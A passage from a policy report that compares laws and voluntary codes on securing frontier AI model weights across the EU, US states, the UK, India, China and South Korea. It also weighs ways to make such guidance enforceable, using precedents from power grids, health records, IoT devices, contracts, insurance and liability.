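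The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators, so that the provider can't see what they are testing. This creates a security problem, because those logs might be the only way to notice someone copying the weights through an evaluator's account. The Commission may use the power only as far as the evaluation requires, and its experts have to maintain security protocols. A sensible arrangement would be to keep the logs but give them to someone other than the provider.

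These powers would allow a thorough security audit but don't require one, so a provider could go years without an evaluation of how it stores its weights. Whether an audit happens depends largely on staffing. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only about five to 15 providers would fall under the strictest duties, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

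Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it considers commitments under the Code when setting the amount. A provider can also be fined for refusing access to its model, so a company that keeps evaluators out to hide poor security still risks a fine.

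Providers of high-risk systems will face the same maximum for breaching their duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, though for smaller companies the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. The Office's inspectors can enter the company's premises and seal its records, but only within the EU, and many of the largest developers keep their main offices and data centres elsewhere.

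### American states make companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders.

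SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, but it can make a company's own promises binding. If a developer's framework requires two people to approve every export of model weights, and the developer lets one engineer export them alone, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A violation would be much harder to prove if the framework promised only "industry-leading safeguards", so the law gives a cautious company a reason to put fewer specific commitments in writing.

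The framework also has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them, but the law doesn't require a security audit. Developers must report unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that rule to tell the state, whereas the EU's Code would require a report within five days.

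New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law, which they did in 2026. Large developers will have to publish and follow a similar framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, whereas California has no specialised supervisor.

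For the developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of turnover. The damage to its reputation might matter more.

### Federal contracts and federal bills

The federal government has done more to require AI security as a customer than as a regulator. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires. The framework must address threats such as tampering and supply-chain attacks, and the department must add it to its procurement rules.

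The act imposes its duty on the department. A developer is bound only when the requirements appear in its contract, so one that never sells to the military can ignore them. If a contractor doesn't meet them, the department can end the contract. A company that knowingly makes false claims about its security to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The department's certification scheme for contractors already uses outside assessors for more sensitive information, so the department could extend the same arrangement to AI.

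Three proposals in Congress would create broader duties, but none was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. Evaluators inside a company could check how it protects its model weights, but a test of whether a model is dangerous to release might not cover that protection.

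### Mandatory words in Britain and India

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, although its provisions are worded as obligations. For example, developers "shall" manage the risks of functions a system doesn't need, and operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they find. A company that doesn't claim to follow the code can disregard these provisions without breaking any law.

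The UK government confirmed in its response to a consultation that the code is voluntary. It also repeated its promise to introduce separate legislation placing binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI. Other laws already apply to parts of an AI system. UK data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data and gives encryption as an example, so it would cover the customer emails in the bank agent's log. It would protect a vendor's weights only so far as they contain personal data.

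India's CERT-In audit guidelines are harder to classify. They are worded as requiring organisations to audit their AI systems, but Mint and Hindustan Times reported that the guidelines bind only approved auditors and state no legal basis or penalty.

CERT-In can bind companies by issuing directions under Section 70B of India's Information Technology Act, and anyone who disobeys one can face up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million rupees. In April 2022 it directed organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, so an Indian bank that hid a break-in would have a clear legal problem. A bank that skipped the audit of its payment agent could argue that the guidelines are advice because CERT-In didn't issue them as a direction. CERT-In might reply that the guidelines' wording shows it meant them to be binding. The bank's argument seems stronger, since a penalty normally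 needs a clear legal basis, but a cautious bank would commission the audit anyway.

### China and South Korea

China's binding security rules mostly apply to computer networks in general. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow a multi-level protection scheme, which grades systems by the harm their failure could cause. An approved organisation must assess level-three systems, such as an important service with many users, every year. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for violations with the most serious consequences. They also added a provision on AI that calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision.

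This gives China a routine outside check backed by a penalty, which most Western AI laws lack. The scheme covers ordinary defences such as access control, logging and encryption, which protect model weights along with everything else on the network. A separate 2023 regulation requires some public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. "Security" has a broad meaning there, and much of the assessment concerns the model's output to users.

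South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to maintain a system for responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry, which can investigate and order corrections. These duties apply to models that meet a government threshold of 10^26 operations and other conditions. The act doesn't set specific protections for model weights. A company that ignores a correction order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

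### The instruments compared

Of these instruments, the EU's rules on general-purpose models come closest to combining a binding duty, specific requirements and a large penalty, but they don't provide for routine outside security audits. China's scheme does, though it isn't specific to AI.

| Instrument | Is there a duty? | Is it specific about security? | Does an outsider verify it? | Maximum penalty |
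|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Lists attacks, but sets no level of resistance | Some biometric systems and products; otherwise self-assessment | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025 | "Adequate" in the Act; attackers and measures in the voluntary Code | When the Commission chooses to evaluate | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
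| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026; the rest from December 2027 | General product security, including data confidentiality | For some important and critical products | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Yes | As specific as the developer's own framework | No mandatory security audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As specific as the developer's own framework | State oversight office; no mandatory security audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
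| US defence act, section 1513 | On the department; on companies through contracts | Depends on the department's framework | Depends on the contract | Loss of contract; triple damages for false claims |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | No, not law | Not settled | Evaluations; government staff inside companies under SAFE AI | None yet |
| UK code of practice | No | Mixed | No | None |
| CERT-In AI audit guidelines | On approved auditors; uncertain for others | Audit domains and risk tiers | Yes, above the lowest tier | None stated |
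| China's Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Detailed for networks, not for weights | Yes, every year at level three | 10 million yuan |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Risk management in general terms | The ministry can investigate | 30 million won |

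## How can voluntary guidance become enforceable?

A company that ignores voluntary guidance on AI security usually faces no penalty, but several other industries have made such guidance binding. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments. The report gives the number of regimes as seven, though its overview lists eight. It also draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom were current employees of AI developers.

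They concluded that a regime needs four elements:

- **Institutional capacity:** a body with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run the regime.
- **Requirements:** a clear account of what companies have to protect and how well.
- **Verification:** audits, inspections, reports or automated checks that show whether companies comply.
- **Enforcement:** fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or public exposure.

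Compliance tended to be lower in regimes with a weak element. The UK's AI security code lacks verification and enforcement, and CERT-In's audit guidelines do not specify a penalty.

### Power grids and patient records

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry responded by creating a body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and because utilities share power, one company's neglect could cause failures elsewhere. NERC itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

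The US power industry still drafts the standards for the grid, but a federal commission now approves them and makes them mandatory. This was a fairly effective way to make guidance binding, because it combined engineers' knowledge with the government's authority. It is less clear how much safer the grid became. A 2019 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that the standards still didn't fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended.

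US health care had a law from the start, but regulators checked compliance poorly. HIPAA, a 1996 act that protects patients' records, covers more than a million organisations and allows penalties up to imprisonment. In the early years of enforcement, the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

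The department's investigative staff then shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. At one point the department had 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 its inspector general found that its audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records. Small providers also struggled to complete the required risk assessments.

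An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, so 60 investigators could get to know every frontier developer well. Finding 60 people who understand both AI systems and state-sponsored hacking would be harder.

### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketched three regimes for AI developers and a fourth option without shared obligations.

Under **government-enforced standards**, Congress would pass a law and an agency in the Commerce Department would apply it. A developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would need a security plan against state attackers, regular audits and penetration tests by government teams. Developers of smaller models would have lighter duties. Example fines start at $100,000 for faults such as late incident reports. For systemic failures, they start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more each day, up to a cap such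 as 2% of annual revenue. The agency could also halt training.

The thresholds would need regular revision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that better algorithms halved the computing power needed every eight months. If that rate continued, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 27 months, and would fall into a lower tier.

**Authorisation for federal use** would apply only to developers whose models federal agencies use. An accredited assessor would test each developer's security, and the authorisation would expire after a set period, such as two years. Models that handle personnel records would need protection equivalent to RAND's SL1 to SL3, while those that analyse secret intelligence would need SL5. RAND's proposed SL5 data centres would only run finished models, but this regime is also meant to prevent tampering during development.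 The government might therefore have to lower the requirement or wait for a supplier that can meet it.

In an **industry-led certification** scheme, developers would form a consortium, write the standards together and submit to outside audits. Members would have to accept the consortium's decisions, and the consortium could withdraw a certificate and publish the reasons. But joining would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out.

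The fourth option is **voluntary collaboration**. Government and industry would write standards together and share intelligence about attackers, and government teams could test developers' defences and help vet their staff. Some of this work would be useful under any regime. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's recommended measures with five existing sets of controls and found no explicit standard for several important measures, such as monitoring how people and software interact with the weights.

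They rated the options as follows:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Elsewhere in the same report, Mitch and colleagues describe the burden of industry certification as moderate. They had little public data on organisations' security under the existing regimes, so they drew no firm conclusion about which approach protects best. The high rating for government enforcement also depends on having a capable regulator, and an agency as understaffed as the one that enforces HIPAA would probably achieve much less.

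### How a smart-device standard became law

The UK's AI security code became a European Standard the same way an earlier UK code had. In October 2018 the government published 13 voluntary guidelines for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI turned them into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parts of that standard are now law in Britain and Australia.

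The UK government decided that voluntary guidance wasn't enough to secure consumer internet-connected devices. Its *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) reported that over 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK in 2018 lacked a comprehensive programme for handling reports of security flaws. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect*, many manufacturers said they would rather be regulated than compete on security. A binding rule would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by spending less on security.

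Parliament passed the law in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover only a small part of the standard. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) matched them to four provisions, which an inspector could check without seeing the manufacturer's internal systems:

| Duty | Provisions of EN 303 645 | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| No universal or easily guessed default passwords | 5.1-1 and 5.1-2 | Compare the passwords on several new devices |
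| A public way to report security flaws | 5.2-1 | Look for the contact details and policy online |
| A stated minimum period for security updates | 5.3-13 | Look for the published period |

SecurityWeek's *IoT Security* explained that the government chose duties that were easy to implement and enforce and would protect consumers against attacks like Mirai. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over large numbers of devices, mainly by trying common default passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. Starting with a few duties also gave manufacturers time to adapt.

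Some respondents to the government's consultation wanted all 13 guidelines to be mandatory, and one warned of a "race to the bottom" if companies followed only the three that were required. The government planned to let ministers add duties later, including protection for stored and transmitted data. It also planned to let them require outside assessment of risky products, but didn't intend to use that power at first. Manufacturers therefore declare their own compliance, even though ETSI has published a method for testing devices against the standard.

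Australia adopted the same three duties, which apply to devices made on or after 4 March 2026, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices*. The manufacturing date matters because the UK law applied to any product still on sale, and companies feared having to scrap old stock. If a company ignores a warning, Australian officials can order it to comply, then to stop selling the product, and finally to recall it.

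The results so far are encouraging but hard to attribute to the law. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of manufacturers worldwide with a way to report flaws rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 40.5% in 2025. The largest yearly rise, from 24.0% to 35.6%, came in 2024, when the UK duties took effect. But the set of manufacturers studied changes each year, which also affects the figures. Only 27.7% of manufacturers in 2025 also gave timelines for dealing with reports, as UK law requires, though some of the others may not sell in Britain.

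Companies' own statements may overstate compliance. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 33 manufacturers, and 58% said they already told the public how to report flaws in all their products. When researchers looked for public evidence of this from 70 companies, they found it for only about a third. The two samples differed, and more than 90% of the manufacturers identified for the survey didn't take part, some because they feared revealing that they didn't comply.

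A law on AI security could start with similarly simple provisions of EN 304 223, such as publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and releasing hashes of model files. A regulator could check both from outside the company. Simple duties suited consumer devices because many attacks exploited guessable passwords. But a law limited to what outsiders can see would do little to prevent the theft of model weights, because a regulator would have to check controls inside the company.

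### Buyers, contracts, insurers and courts

Governments can also make security a condition of their contracts, which binds companies that want those contracts without regulating the whole industry. But they still have to check that the companies comply. The US Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found failures to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and poor protection of sensitive information. Because of these findings, the department's certification scheme now uses outside assessors for many contractors.

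These rules cover only developers that sell to the government, and may not cover all of those developers' systems. Mitch and colleagues point out that US agencies can use frontier models through approved cloud services even if the developer hasn't applied the full set of controls to its own development systems. A copy of the weights in the developer's research environment could therefore be less protected than the copy that serves the agency. Agencies can also undermine the government's own rules, as some did by using unapproved cloud services when the US approval programme fell behind.

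Private contracts can have similar force when one side can't easily refuse them. The payment card industry requires shops and processors to meet a common security standard, and a shop that can't take cards loses sales. Verification has been weak here too. Researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious weaknesses could still be certified.

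A small bank has much less power over an AI developer than a card network has over a shop, and would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. A large cloud company that hosts the developer's models could demand more, although it might also be an investor that wants rapid growth. A developer with its own data centres and many small customers could avoid strict contract terms.

Insurers can refuse cover or charge more when a company lacks particular controls. They can also act on false answers about those controls. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the two sides then agreed to cancel it. Insurers can put pressure on companies that need cover, but a wealthy developer can go without. They also have few past thefts of model weights on which to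 base prices. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from the most damaging state-backed attacks, so insurance does especially little to make developers guard against the attackers that worry governments most.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It can also give legal weight to a voluntary standard, because a court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. A 2018 Ohio law explicitly lets a company defend itself against some data breach lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001.

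The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product was defective. The directive compensates individuals, so a bank couldn't use it to recover business losses. Liability works best when the victim can identify the cause. If criminals used a stolen model in an attack two years after the theft, the victims might never learn which model was used, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

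### Should AI security standards be mandatory?

The main argument for binding rules is that a developer bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a safeguard costs $200 million a year and reduces the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the safeguard saves the developer an average of $50 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If the theft would also cost the public $10 billion, the safeguard saves the public an average of $500 million a year and is well worth its cost.

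This gap is probably widest for attacks by states, because the defences are expensive and the harm may be to national security. Competition widens it further, because a developer that slows down to improve its security may lose ground to one that doesn't. Former employees of frontier developers have attributed lax security to this pressure. A common rule would at least impose the delay on every developer it covers.

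Opponents reply that developers already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property, and many have the money and engineers to do it. Several have published security frameworks though no law required it. Strict rules could also slow American companies while competitors in China face no equivalent. Supporters can answer that a developer loses its lead much faster if a competitor steals its model.

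The cost to small firms is a more serious objection. Many US businesses with fewer than 50 employees say security rules for defence work are a barrier to entering the market. Rules limited to frontier models would spare most small developers, since few can afford to train one. But a large developer might pass its obligations on to a small supplier that has no security team.

Rules can also become outdated. A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered the standards irrelevant. Congress then let the legal authority for the whole programme expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. A binding standard therefore needs someone to keep its text up to date and its legal authority in force.

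Another complaint is that checklists produce compliance without security. An expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may assume they are secure once they complete the prescribed steps. But a security manager they interviewed preferred detailed rules because such rules were easier to understand and follow. Rules that set only the outcome reduce box-ticking, but they require a regulator skilled enough to reject a bad security plan. The strength of the complaint therefore depends partly on the regulator's skill.

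### Do mandatory standards reduce breaches?

The evidence is thin, and much of it concerns duties to disclose breaches rather than prevent them. *Do US BNLs Reduce Firm Data Breaches?* (2024) explains how state breach notification laws were supposed to work. Customers would learn which companies protected data badly and take their business elsewhere, so companies would invest more in security. But *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (George Mason University, 2024) reports that researchers found no evidence of fewer breaches between 2005 and 2019. One of them, Greenwood, blamed a "general numbness" that weakens the effect on a company's reputation.

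Opponents of regulation can cite this as a failed mandate. Supporters can reply that it shows disclosure isn't enough and the law should require the safeguards themselves. The result is more worrying for AI laws that rely mainly on transparency than for those that would set a minimum level of protection.

An analysis of Israeli companies found that adopting more security controls made a breach less likely. Many companies invest in security only after a breach, which can make the spending look useless in a simple comparison, so the analysis used companies' answers about a cybersecurity directive to correct for this. The finding supports the controls, but it doesn't show that every law requiring them would work, since companies might adopt them only on paper.

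Certification has a more mixed record. US hospitals that attested to meeting the first stage of a federal standard for electronic health records had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but they didn't continue to improve the following year. Opponents of certification can argue that an organisation loses interest once it has qualified, which is a reason to repeat the checks and raise the requirements over time.

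None of this research measured protection against a state trying to steal model weights, and counting thefts may never show whether a rule works. If ten developers each had a 4% chance of a theft every year, there would be about two thefts in five years. A law that halved the risk would reduce that to about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Regulators could learn more by having the same kind of test team attack developers before and after a rule takes effect and recording how often the team reaches the weights.
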